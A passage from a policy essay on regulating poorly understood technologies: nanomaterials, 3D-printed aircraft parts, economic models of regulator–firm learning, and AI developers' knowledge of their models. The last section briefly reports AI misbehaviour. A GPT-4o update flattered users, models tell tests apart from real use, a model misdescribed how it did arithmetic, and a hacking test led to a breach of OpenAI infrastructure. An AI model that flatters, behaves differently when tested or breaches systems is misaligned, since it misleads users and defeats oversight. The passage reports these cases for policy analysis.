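The law did not always recognise these differences. In January 2008 the EPA confirmed that a nanoscale form of a chemical on its inventory counted as the same chemical if it had the same molecular identity. A company could therefore start making nanoscale titanium dioxide without filing the notice required for a new chemical. But carbon nanotubes counted as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite. Some manufacturers misunderstood this, so the EPA published a clarification that October.

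European law required companies to register a substance only if they made or imported at least one tonne of it a year. One tonne of a material in 10-nanometre particles has as much surface area as 100 tonnes of it in 1,000-nanometre particles, so a threshold based on weight could miss the materials with the most surface to react.

### Ignorance and ubiquity

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering, called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. They singled out carbon nanotubes because of their resemblance to asbestos. In 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the British government, examined the subject in *Novel Materials in the Environment*.

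The Commission found no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed anyone, but it did not find this reassuring because so few people had looked. It described the problem as governing under "conditions of ignorance and ubiquity". Scientists did not know which new materials were dangerous, or in some cases how to find out, while companies were already putting them into products sold worldwide. This was Collingridge's control dilemma, except that the materials were spreading before scientists understood their risks.

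It proposed a form of governance that would adapt as knowledge improved, and did not recommend a general moratorium. Regulators would look at what a material does and how it behaves, rather than only at its size, and would first test those whose properties suggested the greatest danger. Environmental agencies would monitor nanoparticles in air, water and soil. Companies would have to tell the government which nanomaterials they made and report any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous. A company that reported a suspicion would receive some immunity from criminal liability if the material later caused problems. Airlines' reporting programmes offer similar protection in return for reports.

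The UK Government (2009) accepted much of the diagnosis but not the proposed legal duty to report suspicions, preferring to gather early information through its existing contacts with industry and researchers. It agreed that agencies should monitor nanomaterials but said they did not yet have the instruments to do so.

Adaptive governance depends on new information, which was slow to arrive. Soft Machines' *Deja vu all over again?*, a blog post written on the day the Commission reported, called some of the Commission's messages "depressingly familiar" because the academies had requested the same kind of targeted research in 2004. GAO counted 128 publications on the safety of nanomaterials in 2005 and 721 in 2009, but EPA officials and others told GAO that the studies had so far yielded limited information about risk.

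An industry also becomes harder to redirect as it invests in a particular material. Smith and van Zwanenberg's *Governing Nanomaterials and Other Emergent Technologies* raised this tension between adaptability and the tendency of innovation to continue along established paths. A government can revise its guidance on a nanomaterial much faster than manufacturers can replace the material in hundreds of products.

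### Asking companies to volunteer

Britain had already tried asking companies for information. Defra (2006), the environment department, said there was very little evidence for judging the risks of nanomaterials, which made it hard to know whether existing rules covered them. It proposed that companies and researchers voluntarily submit whatever data they had. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) thought the scheme could be useful but warned that it could not replace directed research.

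DEFRA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme opened in September 2006. Bergeson (2008) reported in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that it had received nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter. The total reached 11 by the end of 2008 and 13 by June 2009.

The EPA started a larger programme in January 2008. In the basic part, companies would send in existing information about their nanomaterials. In the in-depth part, they would work with the agency on a plan for new tests. The agency wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

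Twenty-nine companies and associations had reported 123 materials by December 8, 2008, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). About half came from Strem Chemicals, which sells specialist chemicals to laboratories. Many of the 123 existed only for research. Most submissions described a material's physical properties, its uses, and how the company protected its workers, but very few contained studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Four companies joined the program's in-depth part, all to test carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles.

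To find out what was missing from the reports, the EPA compared them with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products advertised as containing them. It estimated that companies were probably selling 91 existing chemicals in nanoscale form. Companies had reported 28 of these, but only 15 for commercial production and the other 13 for research. Since one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, the gap was larger when the EPA counted separate materials, with about 90% of those probably on the market unreported.

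These estimates are rough. The EPA treated a chemical as commercial if the catalogue listed at least five commercial forms of it, or if at least one consumer product seemed to contain it. Both lists included foreign suppliers, and the EPA did not check whether they sold in the United States. Some products, such as cosmetics, fell outside the chemicals law. The true gap may therefore have been smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for the programme to count as a success.

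The EPA nevertheless called the programme successful because in less than a year it had learned things it would not otherwise have known. But it concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials and said it would consider using its legal powers. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, argued in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that the agency had wasted time on a scheme whose weaknesses its advisers had predicted. One of the group's scientists had sat on the EPA's advisory committee, which recommended in 2005 that the agency start work on compulsory measures as well.

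### Did companies lack data or withhold them?

As with the industrial chemicals that GAO counted, a missing toxicity study could mean that the company had not done one or that it was withholding the results. Economists have a reason to expect silence to signal bad results. If outsiders assume the worst of any company that does not report, companies with good results will report them, and only those with bad results will stay silent. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has any information.

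Suppose 100 companies each make a product with a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example, and that only those with good test results report them. If all 100 have tested, 70 will report, and the regulator can conclude that the other 30 products are dangerous. If only ten have tested, seven will report. Of the remaining 93, three are hiding a bad result and 90 haven't tested, and 27 of those 90 have a dangerous product. The chance that a silent company's product is dangerous is then 30/93, or 32%. That is close to the original 30%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the company's silence.

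The EPA's results suggest that companies mostly lacked toxicity studies rather than withholding them. Even the companies that took part submitted very few, although those with reassuring results had something to gain from sharing them. Many materials were still in the laboratory, and scientists lacked some of the instruments and methods needed to test them. Some companies may have withheld reassuring results because they had paid for the studies and did not want competitors to benefit, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all the missing studies.

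The same explanation does not account for missing information of a more basic kind, because a manufacturer knows what it makes, how much, and what its customers use it for. Most materials on the market went unreported, and some reports left out details of manufacture and use. The EPA could not tell whether participants had listed all their materials. Many participants also marked information as confidential, so outside scientists could not use it.

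France later made such reporting compulsory. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanoparticle substance a year have had to declare it. They submitted more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. That total is not directly comparable with Britain's 13 submissions, because several companies in a supply chain may declare the same material, but it shows that companies could supply this information when the law required it.

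The voluntary schemes therefore had both problems. Companies and regulators alike knew little about the hazards, and asking for existing data could do little about that. But regulators also lacked facts that companies had, which they could have obtained by making reporting mandatory. Participating took time and might draw attention to a company's products, and a company lost nothing by ignoring the invitation.

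### Sharing the work of testing

In 2009 Jae-Young Choi and colleagues estimated that testing the toxicity of the nanomaterials then in use in the United States would cost between $249 million and $1.18 billion, depending on how many needed long animal studies. They also estimated that thorough testing could take 34 to 53 years if companies spent at plausible rates.

In November 2007 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, tried to divide up part of the work by launching a programme to test 14 materials that were on the market or close to it. The British government put the cost at £30 million to £40 million. A lead sponsor would carry out or coordinate all the appropriate and feasible tests for a material, co-sponsors would do some of them, and other contributors would supply data or samples.

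By October 2008, Japan and the United States were leading the work on fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms) and on single-walled and multi-walled carbon nanotubes. South Korea and the United States jointly led the work on silver. Britain and an industry committee led the work on zinc oxide, and they shared the lead on cerium oxide, a fuel additive, with the United States. Government bodies and companies jointly funded the British work on these two materials, a £3.7 million project.

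The arrangement reduced the temptation to wait for somebody else to pay, because each sponsor took responsibility for something specific. It did not remove the temptation entirely. Carbon black, aluminium oxide and polystyrene apparently had contributors but no lead sponsor in 2008, and none of the three was among the 11 materials on which the OECD eventually published results. (Iron also dropped out, and gold joined.)

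The OECD published the files in June 2015, more than seven years after the programme began. According to their disclaimer, quoted by the Food Packaging Forum, the files were meant to show how well standard test methods worked and were not intended for assessing the materials' risks.

Three environmental organisations then commissioned the Institute of Occupational Medicine in Singapore to find out whether regulators could use the files for risk assessment anyway. The Institute screened all 11,500 pages and examined three materials in detail. ECOS, one of the organisations, reported in *11,500-page OECD dossiers on 11 nanomaterials are of “Little to No Value”* (2017) that most of the information was of little or no use for regulatory risk assessment. The main reason was that most studies had not described the test material well enough to show that the results applied to its nanoscale form.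 For example, a study might name the substance without recording whether the particles had clumped together by the time the animals received them.

These organisations wanted stricter regulation, so they had an interest in finding the data inadequate, but other researchers examined the same weak points. *A critical analysis of the environmental dossiers from the OECD sponsorship programme* (2017) checked which test guidelines each study of environmental effects had followed, how the laboratory had suspended the particles in liquid, and whether it had measured them before, during or after the experiment. The timing of the measurements is important because the particles a fish is exposed to in a test tank may be quite different from those supplied. GAO had noticed a similar problem in early studies of nanotubes, some of which did not report the tubes' length. Scientists later learned that length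 affects the danger, and the studies that had left it out were hard to compare with newer ones.

The critics and the OECD were partly talking about different things. Standard chemical tests mostly assume that a substance dissolves or evaporates, so someone had to find out which tests work for solid particles. An OECD (2017) review concluded that the melting-point test applies to nanomaterials, the vapour-pressure test might apply to some of them, and the boiling-point test is inapplicable or adds nothing useful. Later OECD work, including *Evaluation of In Vitro Methods for Human Hazard Assessment*, used the files to decide which laboratory methods needed changing. The programme was therefore more useful as research on testing than on risk, a disappointing result for regulators who had waited since 2007 to learn whether the materials were safe.

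Shared testing was harder for nanomaterials than for recombinant DNA. Biologists already had a reliable test for polyoma virus infection in mice, and most of them worked with the same strain of *E. coli*. The countries testing nanomaterials had to develop the tests while using them, and a result for one kind of nanotube might not hold for another.

### The carbon nanotube experiments

Researchers identified the best-known hazard of a nanomaterial outside both company reporting and the OECD programme. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues, most of them in Edinburgh, tested the suspicion that long carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos. Long asbestos fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Immune cells can remove short fibres but cannot fully engulf long ones, and their failed attempts cause lasting inflammation.

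The team injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice, where the lining resembles that of the chest. Two samples contained many long nanotubes, and two consisted of short or tangled ones. Other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres, or carbon black, which is made of compact carbon particles. Within a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and small clumps of immune cells and scar tissue, much as the long asbestos had. The short and tangled nanotubes and the carbon black had not. Since the nanotubes and carbon black were all carbon, the result pointed to length and shape as the cause.

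The experiment lasted only a week, so it did not show that nanotubes cause cancer. It also did not test whether people would inhale enough long nanotubes, or whether these would travel from the lungs to the lining of the chest. In its summary, the British government said that one step on the way to mesothelioma was the same for nanotubes as for asbestos. Cambridge University advised Defra that nanotubes in consumer products were unlikely to pose a serious risk to the public at the time, though further study was needed. In spring 2009 the Health and Safety Executive recommended strict controls in workplaces.

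Later research added to the evidence that some nanotubes may cause cancer. In 2014 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one multi-walled type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but did not find enough evidence to classify the others. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung tumours, which answered the objection that earlier experiments had relied on injections. In 2022 the scientific committee that advises the EU on classifying chemicals concluded that a wider group of thick, long multi-walled tubes may cause cancer when people inhale them.

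At least seven companies told the EPA in 2008 that they made or sold carbon nanotubes. There is no sign that any of them knew about the hazard and concealed it, so the ignorance seems to have been shared. It was less complete than the ignorance about ozone depletion, because asbestos specialists could say in advance which shape to worry about, much as bacteriologists had known about the weaknesses of K-12. A small and fairly quick experiment then showed that the concern was reasonable. Manufacturers could act on the result by favouring shorter or more tangled tubes where these would work.

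### From voluntary to compulsory reporting

The EPA took nine years to move from its voluntary programme to a compulsory rule, which it issued in January 2017. Companies that had made or processed certain nanoscale materials in the previous three years had to report what the materials were, how much they produced, how they used them, how people might be exposed, and any health and environmental data they already had. A company planning a new nanoscale form generally had to report it 135 days before starting production. The rule exempted small companies and did not require new tests. It therefore made companies share what they knew with the EPA, but did little to reduce ignorance of the hazards.

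The European Union went further by amending REACH, which generally requires companies to supply data before selling a chemical. REACH had always covered nanomaterials in principle, but companies could submit a file on the ordinary substance and say little about its nanoscale forms. Since January 1, 2020, the amended annexes have required companies to describe the size, shape, surface area and surface treatment of each nanoform and provide safety information that applies to it. Companies can group similar nanoforms if they justify doing so. The one-tonne threshold remains, although the Royal Commission had asked for lower limits for nanomaterials. The OECD has likewise recommended since 2013 that governments regulate nanomaterials through their existing chemical laws, using test guidelines adapted to small particles.

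Better data do not prevent disputes about what the data mean, as European litigation over titanium dioxide shows. In an experiment published in 1995, rats developed lung tumours after breathing nanoscale titanium dioxide for up to two years. The EU's scientific committee relied partly on this study when it concluded in 2017 that titanium dioxide was suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The European Commission adopted that classification for certain powders in 2019, and companies that made or used titanium dioxide sued.

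Much of the case concerned whether the rats had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it. If so, almost any insoluble dust might have caused the tumours. The committee had calculated the dust's volume in the lungs from the density of the individual particles. But these particles form clumps with air between them, and if a clump is half air, the same mass of dust fills twice the volume. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, ruling that the committee had made a clear error in its assessment. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on August 1, 2025.

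The courts decided that the authorities had not properly supported their conclusion that titanium dioxide might cause cancer, not that the substance was safe. Under the EU's food law, it lost its approval as a white colouring in 2022 because the European Food Safety Authority could no longer rule out damage to DNA. An additive needs approval before anyone can use it, so doubt about its safety was enough to end the approval. The same doubt weakened the regulator's case for classification, which required a positive finding.

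### Printed metal parts in aircraft

Metal 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, presents a different version of the problem. A common kind of printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts some of it with a laser, and repeats until the part is complete. Engineers can make shapes that they could not cast or machine, and the parts can be lighter. Even with a familiar alloy, small changes in the powder, the laser or the machine can leave pores or cracks inside the metal. A part with such a flaw may look sound and then break after thousands of flights.

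The manufacturer may know much more about its machines than the aviation authority does and still not know how often such flaws will occur. Ordinary testing is slow. To be 95% confident that fewer than one part in 1,000 is defective, a company would have to test about 3,000 parts and find no defects, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it then changes the powder or the laser settings, the old results may no longer apply.

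Bonnin Roca, Vaishnav and colleagues (2017), in *When risks cannot be seen*, proposed that aviation regulators periodically revise their standards for 3D-printed parts and vary the requirements with each company's technological capabilities. They also argued that the best arrangement for other technologies of this kind depends on the number of firms, the strictness of the safety requirements, and the source of the uncertainty.

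Periodic revision would avoid one mistake of the 1976 recombinant DNA Guidelines, which had no procedure for revision. Treating companies differently is more contentious. A large engine maker can study its process closely enough to notice changes, whereas a small supplier that has just bought a printer may need detailed instructions. But different treatment could protect established companies from new competitors. It would also require the regulator to judge a company's competence, and the FAA already depends heavily on manufacturers' engineers for such judgments. A company with excellent engineers may still keep bad news from the regulator, as Boeing did.

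European regulators have also varied the requirements by part. In November 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency described which printed components could go through a lighter certification process because their failure would matter less, as Aviation Week's *Sourcing Low-Criticality Parts for Aircraft with 3D Printing* explains. The agency can usually judge the consequences of a failure even when nobody knows its probability. For example, a cracked cabin fitting is a nuisance compared with a cracked turbine blade, which may destroy an engine. Manufacturers can gain experience with the less important parts before they print the critical ones, although they will not learn much about metal fatigue from printing plastic cabin fittings.

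Aviation regulators have an advantage that regulators of nanomaterials lacked, because a company cannot install a part on an airliner until it has shown that the part is airworthy. The company therefore has to pay for evidence or keep using the older method. The cost of that evidence still limits how widely the industry can use printed metal. In April 2026, Germany's federal institute for testing materials, BAM, was developing faster and cheaper ways to check the quality of printed aircraft parts (BAM, 2026).

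## Economic models in which firm and regulator both have to learn, 1992–2026

A company that wants to install a 3D-printed part in an airliner has to pay for evidence about its safety, and usually has some say in how that evidence is collected. Economists have long studied why firms investigate risks. In Shavell's 1992 model of liability, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. Later models add a regulator who also has to learn, and some of the problems associated with private information remain even though the firm starts with none.

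### Who designs the test

A firm can sway a regulator even if it knows no more than the regulator and honestly publishes every result. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the findings to a judge. The argument also applies to a firm that designs a safety test.

Suppose only three in ten products are safe, and the regulator approves a product if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe. The regulator would approve nothing without a test, and only the safe 30% with a perfect one. The firm can get more products approved with a laxer test that passes every safe product and three in seven of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 products, 30 safe ones and 30 dangerous ones pass. The regulator knows how the test works, so it knows that a product that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being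 safe. It therefore approves 60% of the products, and half of those are dangerous.

If each safe product brings society a gain of 1 and each dangerous one a loss of 1, these 60 approvals are worth nothing overall, while a perfect test would have been worth 30. If the regulator instead required a 90% chance of safety, the firm would need a test that passed no more than about 5% of dangerous products, and the net gain would rise to about 27. But the regulator would then have to reject a product with an 80% chance of being safe, although approving it would do more good than harm.

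The example assumes that the firm controls the test and the regulator cannot order another. The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute gave up this control when they let an independent committee choose the studies.

### Releasing a product in stages

Some risks appear only when people use a product, so a regulator might allow a small release first. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 40, harm of 10 or 100 and a 0.3 chance of danger, releasing the product to everyone is worth 3 on average. Suppose the firm first sells to a tenth of its customers, this trial reveals whether the product is dangerous, and the regulator allows full sales only if it is safe. The trial is worth a tenth of 3, or 0.3. Sales to everyone else are worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 30 = 18.9, for a total of 19.2.

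The calculation assumes that selling to a tenth of the customers does a tenth of the harm. But a microbe that spreads by itself might do all its harm after a small release. The trial of a dangerous product would then bring a benefit of 4 and a harm of 100, a net loss of 96, and the average result would be 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 96 = −7.8.

| Policy | Harm grows with the number of users | A small trial does the full harm |
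|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone at once | 3 | 3 |
| Release to a tenth, then decide | 19.2 | −7.8 |

Between these extremes, the trial is better than immediate release as long as it does less than 64% of the full harm and reveals the danger in time. A year-long trial of asbestos would have revealed almost nothing about cancer, and a regulator reassured by the result would then have approved full sales.

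### Why taxes fail when beliefs differ

Economists often recommend making a firm pay for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this can fail when a developer and a regulator honestly disagree about a risk that neither understands. They see the main problem as getting both sides to learn while limiting harm in the process, rather than getting the developer to reveal what it knows.

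In one model, a developer can first release an algorithm to everyone or only to a sample of users. Everyone sees what the release reveals, and the developer then sells to the whole population or withdraws. A sample of µ users produces useful information with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with a tenth of κ has a 32% chance of producing useful information, and one with a quarter of κ has a 50% chance. Because the first few users add the most to this probability, a trial of some size is worth running whenever full release looks too risky, provided trials have no fixed cost.

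A tax equal to the actual harm would give the developer the right incentives if developer and regulator held the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little. In the earlier example, a fully liable firm that puts the chance of danger at 0.1 expects a profit of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60 = 21, so it sells. A regulator that puts the chance at 0.5 expects society to lose 15.

The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. This can lead to the right decision about full release, but usually not to the right size of trial. A developer who expects good news and large profits wants a big trial because it is more likely to produce a result. To correct this, the regulator would have to base each developer's tax on that developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

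A limit on the number of users in the trial avoids this difficulty. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator's ideal, so the same limit works for all of them and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. The regulator then uses the trial's results to approve full release or order a withdrawal. The policy still works even if developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a developer has since chosen to run such a trial. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, to learn about the risks before releasing the model more widely.

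The argument depends on harm growing with the number of users and on the developer being able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, the regulator in the model can only permit or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the limit only delays a good product. They acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risk.

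### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology as time passes, no matter how few people use it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some sectors would not be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

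A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that time, times the chance that the sector could not switch back, times the lasting cost if it couldn't. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance that the technology is disastrous at 20%. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to 0.2e⁻¹ / (0.2e⁻¹ + 0.8), or about 8%. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not give it up, and that it would then do damage worth one to five times their output.

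With these numbers, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, their formula implies that about 3% of sectors should be using the new one after 20 years, half after 35 and all after about 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies a longer delay here because a more capable technology would also do more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

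Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early. A uniform tax can slow adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt, and the sectors that would harm society most may have little to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems sufficiently unlikely.

The case for waiting depends on whether society can learn about a technology's risks without using it widely. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model in which society learns through adoption instead, so faster adoption can be better if it is reversible. In either case, a year without visible harm is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the harm. The history of industrial chemicals suggests that neither time nor use is enough to reveal risks, because the EPA learned little about most of these chemicals during decades of sales.

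A regulator may also not know what a firm will learn from its research, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that gives the best guaranteed result under this uncertainty. They propose a fixed fee for taking up risky research and a hard limit on how much the firm can do. Below the limit, further research adds no tax, so the fee does not distort the firm's response to bad news. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research can do much worse, because as time passes without a disaster, the firm may become just confident enough to keep going when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped.

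*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In this model, the regulator gets the best guarantee by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and revising the cap as it learns. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it may be waiting for information that could persuade it to stop, and the regulator does at least as well as if it had chosen the pace itself. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, whereas it would be tempted to relax the 90% standard in the testing example.

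The key assumption is that nobody can reverse the scaling up. The firm may learn more than the regulator during it, so an information asymmetry can develop even if neither understood the risks at first. The regulator can adjust the cap based only on what it has learned itself, which is a reason for it to have its own experts.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model three decisions about a new product: when to give up on testing it, when to put it on the market, and when to withdraw it after bad news. A regulator can influence these decisions by requiring approval, ordering withdrawals, or making the firm liable for harm. In the 2022 version, they conclude that the law should shield firms from liability when their activity greatly benefits others, because liability might discourage it. Liability is more useful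 when these benefits are small and firms would otherwise experiment too much. They also find that approval standards should be lenient wherever regulators use them.

Leniency makes sense if the regulator keeps learning after approval and can withdraw the product, but it is harder to defend if withdrawal is expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a case in which information about the harm arrives only after the activity has begun, and undoing the activity is costly. It derives the conditions under which a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its approval.

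These models offer little guidance on whether the firm or the regulator should investigate. In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) let both investigate. The firm divides a limited budget between developing a product and studying its harm. The regulator can act only after the product goes on sale, by investigating, fining the firm or banning the product. They find that the rules that work best once the product is on sale give the firm no reason to study the harm beforehand.

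If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows the actual harm. Discovering it would only bring the firm a fine, which is another source of strategic ignorance. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes the actual harm, but then imposes a fine that takes all the profit. For example, a firm that could earn 40 gains nothing by showing that the harm is only 10, because the fine is 40. It would keep 30 if the fine equaled the harm.

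Figueroa and colleagues therefore recommend that when regulators find a technology hard to investigate, they should ban it if the harm remains unknown and be lenient with firms that disclose what they find. This resembles REACH's "no data, no market" rule combined with the leniency of airlines' reporting programmes. The recommendation depends on the assumption that the regulator cannot act before the product goes on sale. An agency that can demand tests before approval does not need to rely on the firm's fear of a later ban.

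### Always avoiding the worst outcome

Most of these models give each party a single probability of harm. Someone who can say only that the chance that a product is dangerous is between 0.2 and 0.4 may behave differently. They might refuse to pay 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the product is dangerous, because it may be worth only 0.2. They might also refuse to sell the ticket for 0.3, because it may be worth 0.4.

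Chambers and Melkonyan (2010), in *Regulatory Policy Design in an Uncertain World*, represent the beliefs of both regulator and firm by ranges of this kind. They find that if the regulator can base its contract only on the product's quality, and the firm's beliefs are ambiguous enough, the best policy is a standard that allows no risk. If the firm's beliefs were more definite, a different standard might be best.

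A regulator that has no estimate of the probabilities might follow the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, a sale could lose 60 and a ban loses nothing, so the rule favours a ban even if the chance of danger is one in a million. It would also forbid the staged release, which could lose 6, and any safety test that cost money, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would never find out that most of the products were safe.

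The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, adding that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would surely take the second.

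Sunstein objects that real precautions usually cost too much to meet Rawls's second condition. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would ban it, although a country could easily bear the loss. A society that spent heavily to remove every possible catastrophe of unknown probability might also have nothing left to prevent serious harms it knew were 90% likely.

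He rejects one criticism economists have made of the rule, that it implies infinite aversion to risk, because this assumes probabilities that nobody has. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding the worst case. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities.

Those who fear irreversible harm reply that society may not get a chance to correct its mistake. In a 2014 paper that Sunstein quotes, Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue that a lack of observed harm does not rule out hidden risk, and that nobody should expose an entire system to something whose potential harm they do not understand. Ozone depletion supports their first point. Their main example, genetically modified crops, supports them less, since Sunstein thinks worries about such crops now look badly out of date.

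Acemoglu and Lensman give a better argument for caution, because the planner in their model adopts the technology slowly despite being risk-neutral. Irreversible damage is enough to make waiting worthwhile when waiting brings information. Unlike maximin, their model allows more use as the danger seems less likely. Sunstein also accepts strong protective measures when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. The practical disagreement is therefore largely about whether society could still stop the harm after learning of the danger, and whether a small trial could itself cause the catastrophe.

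### Courts or legislatures

Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov argue in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* that when nobody can calculate a technology's risk, the choice of regulator should depend on whether the possible harms are known. Courts should take the lead when the harms are obvious and only their probability is unknown, as with self-driving cars, because people who sue over accidents bring judges information about them at no cost to the court. When nobody can foresee the kinds of harm, as the article argues is true of 3D printing, the decision depends on how much uncertainty people will tolerate, and elected legislatures are better at weighing such preferences.

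Kołacz and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are no more credible than their assumptions. The most important assumption is that courts get facts more cheaply than legislatures do. That is reasonable for car crashes, where the victim and the cause are usually plain, but less so for a chemical that may cause cancer decades later. They also point out that litigants will not pay for expensive research. A person suing for £50,000 will not commission a £100,000 study, however useful to everyone else, while a parliament can pay for one from public funds.

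Legislatures may be better placed to decide how much uncertainty to accept, but they can be slow to revise that decision, as Congress was with the Toxic Substances Control Act. A statute that sets the acceptable level of uncertainty and lets an agency adjust the detailed rules would fit the learning models better than leaving everything to either courts or legislators. The agency would still need a procedure for changing those rules.

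## What AI developers know about their models that governments do not, 2022–2026

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of AI regulation, neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm an algorithm will do. Companies that build frontier models often say they are in a similar position. But they run models that no outsider has seen, and they hold records of training, testing and use that no government could compile for itself.

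### Why developers cannot read a model's abilities off its design

A frontier language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Developers do not choose the weights themselves but write a training program that sets them. In pretraining, the program has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, the program then rewards the model for good answers, such as code that works. Neither the developers nor anyone else can tell from the program or the weights whether the finished model could plan a cyberattack or would deceive its users.

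OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a similar point in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that engineers designed older software piece by piece, whereas training is a simpler but "less interpretable process".

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights do. In March 2025 a team at the AI developer Anthropic traced how one of its smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. The tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

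Developers have therefore learned much of what their models can do by trying them. In February 2022 Anthropic researchers cited OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. Versions with up to 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full 175-billion-weight model got 80%. Other researchers argued in 2023 that such jumps partly reflect how researchers score the answers. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets 12.5% of three-digit answers entirely right, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets 73%. A developer who tracked accuracy per digit would have had more warning, but would first have had to know to track it.

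Models' behaviour has also surprised developers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's automated tests and user trials had looked good, but it had no specific test for flattery. On July 19, 2026, tests of models' hacking skills led to a breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI published an account of the breach as one of its reports on misaligned behaviour, and dprkay (2026) shared it on the forum LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform*.

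The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. One reason is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests, even with complete access to the models, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

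### What stays inside the company

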